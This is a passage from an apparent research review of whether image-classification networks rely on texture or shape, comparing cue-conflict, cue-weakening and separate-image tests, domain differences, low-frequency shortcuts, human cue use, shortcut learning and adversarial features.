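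To make a pair, they started with random noise and used an image generator to turn it gradually into a picture. At each step, they combined two sets of changes from the generator, one that moved the image towards a wolf with the pieces in one order and one that moved it towards an elephant with the pieces in another. The test has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. The table compares four of the models. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy comes from Geirhos and colleagues.

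| Model | Training | Pairs with both pictures correct | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The second and fourth models are both vision transformers with 16-pixel patches and have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP classified 56 pairs correctly and the other only 17, so the transformer design alone does not explain SigLIP's result. The best models scored almost as high as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

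Training on stylized images, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raise the shape-bias score, but they had little or no effect on this test. Across all 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Maps of the image regions that most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images showed that it still depended on small, texture-rich fragments.

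According to Kim and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wen and colleagues took a related approach, measuring how much networks' responses change when the global shape is degraded. In their title, Wen and colleagues ask whether resistance to style transfer is the same as a global shape bias. Doshi and colleagues' results suggest that it is not.

To find out how DINOv2 recognised the arrangements, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially if the restricted layer was in the middle of the network. The score barely changed when they blocked only those nearby patches. The model apparently needs to combine distant parts of the picture, as one would expect if it recognises overall form.

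However, the pictures imitate paintings, and some of SigLIP's advantage could come from training on a huge collection of web images, which probably contains more paintings than ImageNet. Comparing the models' internal responses reduces this concern but does not remove it. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, sharing the same pieces did not make the responses to pictures of different animals more similar. In every layer of ResNet-50, responses to pictures that shared pieces were more similar than responses to other pairs, even when the pictures showed different animals.

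The test also predicts other model behaviour better than the shape-bias score does. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the shape-bias score. For a test of whether models rely on the object or the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues did not set cues against each other. They weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy was left:

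$$\text{accuracy kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue weakened}}{\text{accuracy on the original photographs}}$$

A network that correctly classifies 90% of the original images and 72% of the altered versions keeps 80% of its accuracy. A network that loses more accuracy relies more on the cue.

The researchers used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories. They smoothed away texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only when their colours are similar and so keeps most edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape as well.

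Twenty people saw the images as briefly as in the 2018 experiment. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons, or clicked a button marked "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a scrambled image from having seen the original.

The researchers also tested 12 networks. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 50%. The table shows the share of their accuracy that people and seven of the networks kept.

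| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
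| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The six-by-six shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 results may have reflected this reliance. The modern training recipe, which is longer and includes more varied image alterations, raised the figure for the six-by-six shuffle from 28% to 62% without changing the network's design. The ordinary ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 trained this way, so the researchers doubt that transformers inherently rely more on shape.

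The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rule. If the most probable category counts as the network's answer even when its probability is below 50%, the basic ResNet-50's result for the six-by-six shuffle rises from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXt V2's rises from 65% to 75%, almost the human level.

The table also partly supports the 2018 comparison. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. By this measure too, the network depends on texture much more than people do, although it depends more on local structure than on texture or colour.

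### Whether the networks rely on local shape or on texture

The comparison between 28% and 80% is unfair because the shuffle removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. Burgert and colleagues used fine variations in brightness to measure how much texture remained in an image, and the match between its edges and the original's to measure how much shape remained. By these measures, the six-by-six shuffle left 18% of the shape, whereas the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. The network may have kept 80% of its accuracy partly because it could still use the remaining texture. A stronger filter would not solve the problem, because the filters that removed more texture also did more damage to the edges.

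The shuffle also creates straight edges where tiles meet. In a control test, the researchers copied the narrow strips along these edges onto the original photographs without moving any tiles. The table shows the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 for the three grids they tested, which did not include six by six.

| Grid | Edges added, tiles in place | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95% | 92% |
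| 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy much more than the added edges did, so the edges cannot explain the whole result. But with an eight-by-eight grid, the edges alone lowered accuracy to 54%, and they probably caused some of the loss with the six-by-six grid too. The added strips also interrupt real contours slightly, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

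Familiarity with such edges may help explain the benefit of modern training. CutMix, a common technique, creates abrupt straight edges by pasting a rectangle from one training photograph onto another. Four of the eight convolutional networks used CutMix, according to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, and these four kept 44 to 65% of their accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle, compared with 22 to 42% for the other four. The networks differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that some may have learned to tolerate cut-up images without relying less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge more generally that image alterations used in training can resemble those used in the test.

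The choice of photographs favours the basic network. Apart from some added by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens, they were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs may contain several strong cues, so losing one does little harm. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, not 80%. The loss may also be larger because telling 1,000 classes apart requires finer distinctions. The six-by-six shuffle still did more harm than smoothing, leaving 24% on average and proving more damaging in 88% of the classes.

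As one might expect, recognition of corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape, while recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers, stingrays and bath towels depended unusually heavily on texture. A single figure for a network's bias therefore combines classes that the network recognises in different ways.

The six-by-six shuffle destroys most of the small patches that a BagNet could use to classify an image. BagNets reach 86.4% top-5 accuracy using patches 33 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel image, each tile of the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square fits inside it in only 25 positions. That makes 900 positions for all 36 tiles, compared with almost 37,000 in the uncut image. The shuffle leaves only about 2% of these squares intact, whereas the three-by-three shuffle leaves about 43%, so even a network that relies on such small patches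 may cope poorly with the six-by-six shuffle.

A network that relied on patches of roughly this size should do fairly well after the three-by-three shuffle and badly after the six-by-six one, as the basic ResNet-50 did. This result fits Brendel and Bethge's account of networks that gather evidence from small regions. It also suggests that the network needs more than very fine texture, because about 65% of 9-pixel squares stay intact after the six-by-six shuffle.

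It does not establish that the evidence in those regions is shape, because a cut could make coarse fur harder to recognise, just as it could an eye. Burgert and colleagues also count even small contours and parts as shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture can include them. A network that identifies a field of bottles by the curve of their necks relies on local shape under the first definition and responds to texture under the second. The disagreement is partly about words, but both groups agree that the network can succeed without the object's overall arrangement.

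### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures preference, or which cue determines a network's answer when two cues indicate different classes. Burgert and colleagues measure reliance, or how much accuracy depends on a cue when all the cues indicate the same class. A network can show a strong preference for a cue without relying on it strongly.

Suppose elephant hide adds 4 points to a network's score for "elephant" and an elephant's outline adds 2, while a cat's outline adds 2 points to the score for "cat". A photograph of an elephant gets 6 points for "elephant" and none for "cat". If a filter removes the hide, "elephant" still wins 2 to 0, so the network loses no accuracy. But a cat with elephant skin gets 4 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat". This network always classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet by Burgert and colleagues' measure it does not rely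 on texture at all.

ResNet-50 could therefore keep most of its accuracy without texture and still classify a cat with elephant texture as an elephant. Burgert and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against the claim that ImageNet networks need texture to recognise objects, but weaker evidence against a texture bias, because none of their images set texture against shape. Their objections to the cue-conflict images still matter, since a network may classify those images by texture only because they contain so much of it.

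### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The researchers collected 300 photographs for each class. They turned objects from the shape classes into white contours on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them to fill the image.

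The measure uses the position of the right class in a network's ranking of all the possible classes. If $r_i$ is that position for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose that the right class comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary top-1 accuracy would be 33%, and would treat second place and hundredth place as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues calculate the sensitivity separately for shape and texture, then define the preference for shape as

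$$\frac{S_{\text{shape}}}{S_{\text{shape}} + S_{\text{texture}}}$$

This measure is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities appear alongside it, so a reader can see whether a network recognises both cues well or both badly.

People found the new images much easier to identify. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images. The comparison isn't entirely even, because 66 people judged the new images and only 22 the old ones, and those who saw the old images had to name both cues in each. But 0.29 is low enough to confirm that people often could not identify the original textures.

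Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the old ones, while the more detailed results in their appendix give 0.50 and 0.78. Either way, the network recognises the two cues about equally well when each appears alone. The table shows several networks' sensitivities, taken from the same appendix, alongside their shape-bias scores on the cue-conflict images.

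| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Shape-ResNet | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

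The last row shows how misleading the old score can be. Strong adversarial training raised the score from 22% to 74%, but made the network less sensitive to both shape and texture. The modern training recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at recognising textures, but the score hardly changed.

These results also include the scores that the 2018 study left out for its two jointly trained networks. Shape-ResNet scores only 23%, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. It therefore became more accurate and better at object detection without developing a strong preference for shape on the cue-conflict test, though it did become more sensitive to shape.

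Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2, which saves memory but makes the networks less accurate. As the networks got worse, the old score rose, while both sensitivities measured on the new images fell.

The researchers also hoped to resolve a contradiction in how the shape-bias score relates to ImageNet accuracy, because the relationship reverses depending on whether the training method or the network design varies. On the new images, a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50 networks were better with both cues, so this result does not mean that networks improve by ignoring texture.

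Convolutional designs with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape (a correlation of 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. The two BagNets and ResNet-50 in the table follow this pattern for shape. The designs also differ in depth and other respects, and Kim and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove causation.

### Kim and colleagues' criticism of the other tests

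Kim and colleagues argue that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for the low-level texture that remains after filtering, and that their measure is still a ratio. The first point is sound, and Burgert and colleagues list it among their own limitations. The second is weaker, because the ratio compares a network's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on intact photographs. Burgert and colleagues also report the accuracy on intact photographs, so readers can see when a network recognizes objects poorly, which the shape-bias score can hide.

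Kim and colleagues also compared how the tests responded to different ways of training ResNet-50. They expected four groups of methods, including training on stylized images and with distorted textures, to increase the preference for shape. They expected adversarial training to have no effect. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five expectations. Tartaglini and colleagues' test showed no significant change for any group, while Burgert and colleagues' test indicated a shift towards texture for the methods designed to promote shape.

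This is a questionable way to choose between tests because it assumes that the training methods work as intended, which is one of the things such a test should check. Mummadi and colleagues had already found that training on stylized images can improve robustness for reasons other than shape, so a method's purpose does not reliably predict its effect.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four groups showed a significant change, but adversarial training did. They see this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but it also means the results may not apply to the many ImageNet classes that people recognise by a mixture of cues. Removing the manual checks on image quality did not change the main findings.

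They acknowledge that contour drawings may not capture an object's three-dimensional form or how it looks from other angles, and that the texture images may retain some impression of shape. White contours on black are also unlike ordinary training photographs. On average, convolutional networks' first choices were correct for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, so the unfamiliar style may still lower the measured sensitivity to shape.

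The more basic limitation is that REFINED-BIAS never puts shape and texture in conflict, although Kim and colleagues call its ratio a preference. ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to the two cues, meaning that it recognises hourglasses from their contours about as well as strawberries from their surface. This does not predict whether it would call a strawberry-textured hourglass an hourglass or a strawberry.

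## 2021 to 2026: tasks and observers for which texture matters

An hourglass is easiest to recognise by its contours and a strawberry by its surface, so no single preference suits every class. The best cue also depends on the application, and networks trained on satellite images rely on texture much more than those trained on everyday photographs. Human preference is not always a good guide to the right cue. In one set of experiments, people ignored the cue that best predicted the answer.

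### Which cue identifies which class

In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue that the best cue for recognising an object depends on what the alternatives are. Their example is a zebra, which differs from a horse mainly in its stripes but from a car painted with zebra stripes mainly in its shape. To measure how much each cue could contribute, they cut objects out of their backgrounds and made three reduced versions of each. The shape version shows only the estimated depth of each point within the object's outline. The texture version combines four grey patches from inside the object. The colour version scrambles the image, keeping its colours but not its layout.

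They then chose three groups of ImageNet classes by intuition: 12 that seemed to depend on shape (such as vehicles), 14 on texture and 17 on colour. For each group they trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version. They also showed the reduced images to 109 people, in 3,270 trials, with two ordinary photographs of every class for reference.

| Classes chosen for | Network, shape only | Network, texture only | Network, colour only | People, shape only | People, texture only | People, colour only |
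|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 84% | 71% | 90.0% | 49.0% | 16.8% |
| Texture | 64% | 81% | 65% | 33.1% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| Colour | 70% | 73% | 82% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 46.5% |

In every row, networks and people both did best with the cue for which the researchers had chosen the classes. In the second row, people did only seven points better with texture than with shape. If the trials were divided evenly, each figure is based on about 360 of them, so chance could account for much of that difference.

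Even for the classes chosen for shape, a network that saw only texture patches was right 84% of the time. Averaged over the three groups, networks were right 79% of the time with texture alone, 75% with shape alone and 73% with colour alone. Some of the accuracy with texture patches may come from local shape, as with the patches that BagNets use. The colour versions may also retain some texture, because the scrambling keeps the overall strength of coarse and fine variation. Still, the surfaces in such photographs help a network identify the class.

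People and networks did equally well with shape in the first row, but the networks did much better with texture and colour in every row. The difference is partly due to practice, because the networks trained on about 800 images per class in each reduced form, whereas people saw two ordinary photographs.

Ge and colleagues also joined the three networks with a small final classifier and estimated how much each cue contributed to its answers. If $V_s$ is the list of shape features and $p^k$ the probability of class $k$, the contribution of shape is

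$$S_s^k = \max\left(0, \sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s}\, V_s\right)$$

A feature contributes more when it is large and when a small change in it would alter the probability. In a dataset of bird species, which are similar in build and all have feathers, colour contributed most. In a dataset of vehicles, no cue was dominant overall, but the network relied mainly on shape for boats and on colour for military vehicles, which were always green. These results come from a network that receives the cues already separated, so an ordinary network, which has to extract them from the same pixels, may weight them differently.

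### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues extended their method, which weakens one cue at a time, to 15 datasets, using ResNet-50 throughout. Five, including ImageNet and collections of flowers and pets, contain everyday photographs. Five are medical and cover tissue samples, retinas, blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The other five contain high-resolution satellite and aerial images of places such as farmland and beaches.

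The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

$$\text{accuracy kept} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With five equally likely classes, chance accuracy is 20%. A network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% therefore keeps half of its accuracy above chance (30 of 60 percentage points).

| Images | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
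|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Moderate loss for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large loss in most datasets |
| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Substantial loss in all five datasets | Notable loss |

The satellite result makes sense because many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns without a characteristic outline, so a network should use texture to recognize them.

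A single label such as "colour" makes the medical result look more uniform than it is. The chest X-rays have no colour to remove. The network trained on retinal images classified only 57.5% of images correctly, so its behaviour is weak evidence of which cue a good classifier would need.

The photograph networks, except those for ImageNet itself, were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues also trained the photograph networks from random weights, these networks relied more on texture and colour than the pretrained versions had. Local shape still mattered more for them than for the medical and satellite networks.

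Pretraining on ImageNet had a similar effect on the satellite networks. Pretrained networks lost up to 7% more accuracy from shuffling than networks without pretraining, and up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed. If ImageNet simply taught networks to favour texture, one would expect the reverse.

The researchers checked only on ImageNet photographs how much texture the smoothing filter removes, which weakens the comparison between domains. Images of farmland from above may contain more of the fine detail that the filter erases, so part of their larger loss may come from the filter altering them more.

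Burgert and colleagues cite a 2022 study of skin-lesion images in which Lucieri and colleagues caution that the cues in medical images are entangled and that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive. The results for skin lesions are consistent with this warning, since removing colour reduced performance considerably and smoothing the texture reduced it little. They do not test the warning, however, because none of the networks was trained specifically to use shape. The skin network's accuracy was 79.1% across all images but only 54.4% when each class counted equally, so it did poorly on the rarer kinds of lesion, and its average reliance on colour may not hold for them.

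### When networks neglect fine detail

These experiments measure which cue a network uses, but that cue may not be the most informative one. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine detail should decide the answer and found that networks relied mostly on coarse information.

Any image can be written as a sum of wave-like patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, like the shading from one side of a room to the other, and high-frequency patterns change quickly, like the weave of a cloth. The researchers used the discrete cosine transform to split each image into such patterns, then grouped them into components from coarse to fine. To see what a trained network relied on, they removed one component at a time from the test images and recorded the loss in accuracy. To see whether the network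 would do better without the coarse components, they trained and tested a new network on images without them.

The four main tasks were to identify types of colorectal tissue, fabrics and ground surfaces, and to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, served as a comparison. On all four texture tasks, ResNet-50 relied heavily on a few of the coarsest components, and removing them raised its accuracy by up to 10 points. On CIFAR-10, it relied on the components more evenly, and its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

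An image without its coarse components contains less information than the original. A perfect learner could ignore those components and do at least as well with the full image, so the improvement from removing them shows that the network had not learned to make enough use of the fine detail in full images.

For ground surfaces, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.0% when the researchers removed only the coarsest component, which is the average brightness of each colour channel. It peaked at 76.8% with four components removed. These figures are averages over six training settings with the same optimiser. Most of the gain therefore came from preventing the network from using a picture's overall brightness and colour, which may depend on the weather as much as on whether the ground is gravel or grass.

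The fabric dataset consists of photographs of people wearing the garments, so the coarse components also include the background and the wearer's body. Şirin and colleagues rebuilt images from the components that mattered most to each network. The images for the ordinary network showed backgrounds and broad shapes, while those for the network trained without coarse components showed fine detail.

This is the reverse of the usual account of ImageNet, where the complaint is that a network uses an elephant's hide instead of its outline, and blurring the images makes its answers more like people's. Here the designers want the network to use the surface, but it relies on broad shapes and shading, so they remove coarse information. A fixed bias toward texture cannot explain both cases. They are easier to reconcile if networks rely on whichever useful cue is most available, as Hermann, Mobahi and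 colleagues proposed. Overall brightness is present in every part of an image and takes almost no computation to extract, whereas a weave requires many precise filters.

The pattern also affected robustness. Simulated fog, which mainly alters coarse components, lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70 points, and networks trained without those components recovered up to 40 of the lost points. Mild blur hardly affected the ordinary networks, because they made little use of fine detail. In some cases, it lowered accuracy more in the networks trained without coarse components.

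Şirin and colleagues call this reliance a low-frequency shortcut, although it lowers accuracy even on test images from the same source as the training set, where shortcuts in the usual sense succeed. Their remedy raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four network designs with the tissue, fabric and ground datasets. The two exceptions were vision transformers on fabrics. On images of galaxies and a set of low-resolution satellite images, where coarse information was evidently useful, the remedy lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about one point but raised it on damaged ones by 3 to 7 points.

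Removing coarse components from images of the ground surfaces affected large pretrained models differently. It raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5 points, left DINOv3's roughly unchanged at first and sharply lowered CLIP's. The researchers take CLIP's drop as a sign of heavy bias towards coarse information. But they trained only a final layer and kept the rest of the model fixed, so some of the drop may have occurred because CLIP had probably never seen this kind of image.

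On tissue images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 84%, and 88% without the coarse components. CONCH, a model pretrained on pathology images and text, reached 82%, and Hibou-L, pretrained on pathology images alone, reached 90%. Both pretrained models have more than ten times as many weights as the ResNet.

### Cues that people overlook

If the best cue varies between tasks, a good learner should be able to change cues when a new task requires it. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested whether people and networks do this. Each image showed a figure from one of five invented categories, built from segments that were made of small coloured patches. The figure's overall shape predicted its category, and so did a second cue. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the colour and position of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of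 the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Average patch size is the closest of these to a texture.

Twenty-five people learned each version from feedback. The researchers then tested them on new images that had both cues, only one, or a shape from one category and the second cue from another. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

When both cues predicted the category perfectly, people learned only the shape in the first three experiments. They scored between 20% and 24% when given only the other cue. But when the other cue was the colour of the whole figure, 13 people relied on colour and 12 on shape. Almost nobody seemed to learn both cues.

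Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable by training on images of which one in five had no coherent shape, while every image still had the second cue. People continued to use shape in the same three experiments, and scored between 18% and 24% with only the second, more reliable cue. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet already favoured the second cue when the two were equally predictive, and relied on it almost exclusively once shape became less reliable.

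Someone who used only shape, and guessed when there was none, could still be right on 84% of the training images, so people may have had little reason to look for anything better. Another experiment therefore removed the predictive shape and left only one of four other cues. The network learned all four, while people reached 98.7% accuracy with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% with patch size, but only 21.5% with the colour of one segment and 17.5% with the single patch.

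People could partly learn to use patch size on its own, but ignored it when shape was available. Shah and colleagues' networks likewise did not use a harder cue that they were able to learn. People and networks may both tend to rely on one sufficient cue, but differ in which cues are easy for them to learn.

Lack of attention alone did not explain people's difficulty with the segment and single-patch cues. In a final experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people what kind of cue to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. The groups, of ten people each, still performed at chance with these two cues. The researchers suggest that comparing several colours or positions with those remembered from earlier images demands too much of people's working memory, a limit that networks do not have.

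They also tested whether earlier training could give a network the same persistence. A ResNet-50 trained first on Stylized-ImageNet used shape more when both cues were equally predictive, but it switched to the other cue when that one was more predictive, even with 49 of its 50 layers frozen. Park and colleagues found a similar lack of persistence in networks that had first learned from unreliable textures. People have a lifetime of experience with objects, far more than a network gets from one dataset.

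These experiments weaken the case for treating human preference as the standard of correct vision. People chose shape even when it was the less reliable cue, and they seem to have been unable to use some other cues at all. A network that matched them would have to ignore useful evidence. On the other hand, a single coloured patch could accompany a category by accident, and then people's inability to use it would protect them from error. The stimuli are also very different from fur and hide, so they reveal more about how people choose cues than about natural texture.

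How closely a network resembles people may also depend on whether it is compared with their answers or their brains. Jagadeesh and Gardner reported in 2022 that human visual cortex represents objects in a texture-like way. If so, people's preference for shape need not mean that their visual system encodes objects mainly by shape. ImageNet networks show the reverse pattern, because their layers contain more shape information than their answers reflect. A network could therefore label a cat with elephant skin very differently from people and still represent the picture in a similar way.

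## 2019 to 2026: whether an unintended predictive cue is a shortcut

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues wrote that ImageNet networks may be taking a "shortcut" by relying on local texture, and that this could be seen as "a version of Occam's razor". Calling it a shortcut is a criticism, but the comparison to Occam's razor is closer to praise, because scientists usually prefer the simplest rule that fits the data. Researchers have since tried to define shortcuts more precisely, and texture has proved hard to classify.

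### Where intention enters the definition

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explicitly defined a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works on all three kinds of image.

In one illustration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when researchers moved the objects, because it had learned to classify them by position. A rule that counted white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

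Location, pixel count and shape fit the training images equally well, so nothing in those images makes shape the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations, and that a network could not possibly infer from the training data which solution is intended.

A classifier's intended use also determines which tests count, because almost any rule will fail some test. A rule that depends on fur fails on sketches, and one that depends on overall shape fails when a picture is cut up and the pieces are shuffled. VGG-16 classified most scrambled photographs correctly, whereas people in Baker and colleagues' experiment could rarely name rearranged silhouettes. If a system were meant to identify animals from torn scraps of photographs, the human reliance on shape would be the shortcut,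 which sounds absurd only because we know that people normally want something else from a classifier.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test: its images differ clearly from the training images, it has a well-defined intended solution, and most current models struggle with it. They give cue-conflict images as one example. But the instructions to participants in the 2018 experiment included the statement "There is no right or wrong answer", so the images meet the second condition only if one assumes an intended solution that the experiment did not specify.

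Their judgment of the cat with elephant skin is milder than the word "shortcut" suggests. They accept that texture is an important attribute of an object and is often enough to classify it, but they object to a network that defines an object by texture alone and ignores shape entirely. Later experiments found that ImageNet networks do not ignore shape entirely, since their layers retain much of the information about it and this information has some influence on their classifications.

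The same paper includes an anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. They had solved the maze, but the experimenters were wrong about their eyesight. Part of the criticism of ImageNet networks is likewise about what researchers concluded. They had inferred from high accuracy that the networks recognised objects as people do, and that inference was unsound whether or not texture is a legitimate cue.

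### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They argued that these changes alter patterns that really do indicate the class. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes of the training data or of high-dimensional geometry. Ilyas and colleagues based their argument on the training objective instead of human expectations. Training only for accuracy does not favor a tail or ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

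For a problem with two classes, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each image $x$. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose that $f$ is always $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label for 80 images in 100. Its average agreement with the label is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If small changes to the images can reverse it for only 10 of those 80, the worst-case average is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and the feature is robust. If they can reverse it for all 80, the worst-case average is $-1$. The feature is still useful on ordinary images, but someone who alters the images can make it wrong on all 100.

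To test whether fragile features carry real information, the researchers made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, change its pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and label the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

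They chose the false labels in two ways. In one version, each image got a random label. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". The fixed version is the harder test because the visible features of dogs then consistently predict "cat", and a network that learned to use those features would do badly on real photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
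|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, a network reached 43.7% even though everything a person could see pointed to the wrong class. It must therefore have learned cues that do predict the class but are invisible to people.

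In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy and much better resistance to adversarial changes. They concluded that vulnerability to such changes comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

The main replies, which the paper summarises, narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that information from visible features had leaked into the images with random labels and could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the result with fixed labels, because there it would have lowered accuracy. Goh also pointed out that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one would meet the definition of a useful fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede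 this, but answer that a network trained on such combinations could not have classified ordinary photographs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and a network cannot learn to classify from them, which suggests that some adversarial examples are bugs.

Elephant hide is more plausibly a legitimate cue than any of these patterns, because people can see it and can name a close-up of it. But the experiment shows success only on photographs from the original source, where every shortcut succeeds by definition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues accept that the invisible patterns are highly predictive, but still attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning. The two groups disagree less about the facts than about whether a predictive feature is the wrong one to use if it fails under a change that people consider irrelevant. Ilyas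 and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes should not matter, and argue that designers will have to build those assumptions into training.

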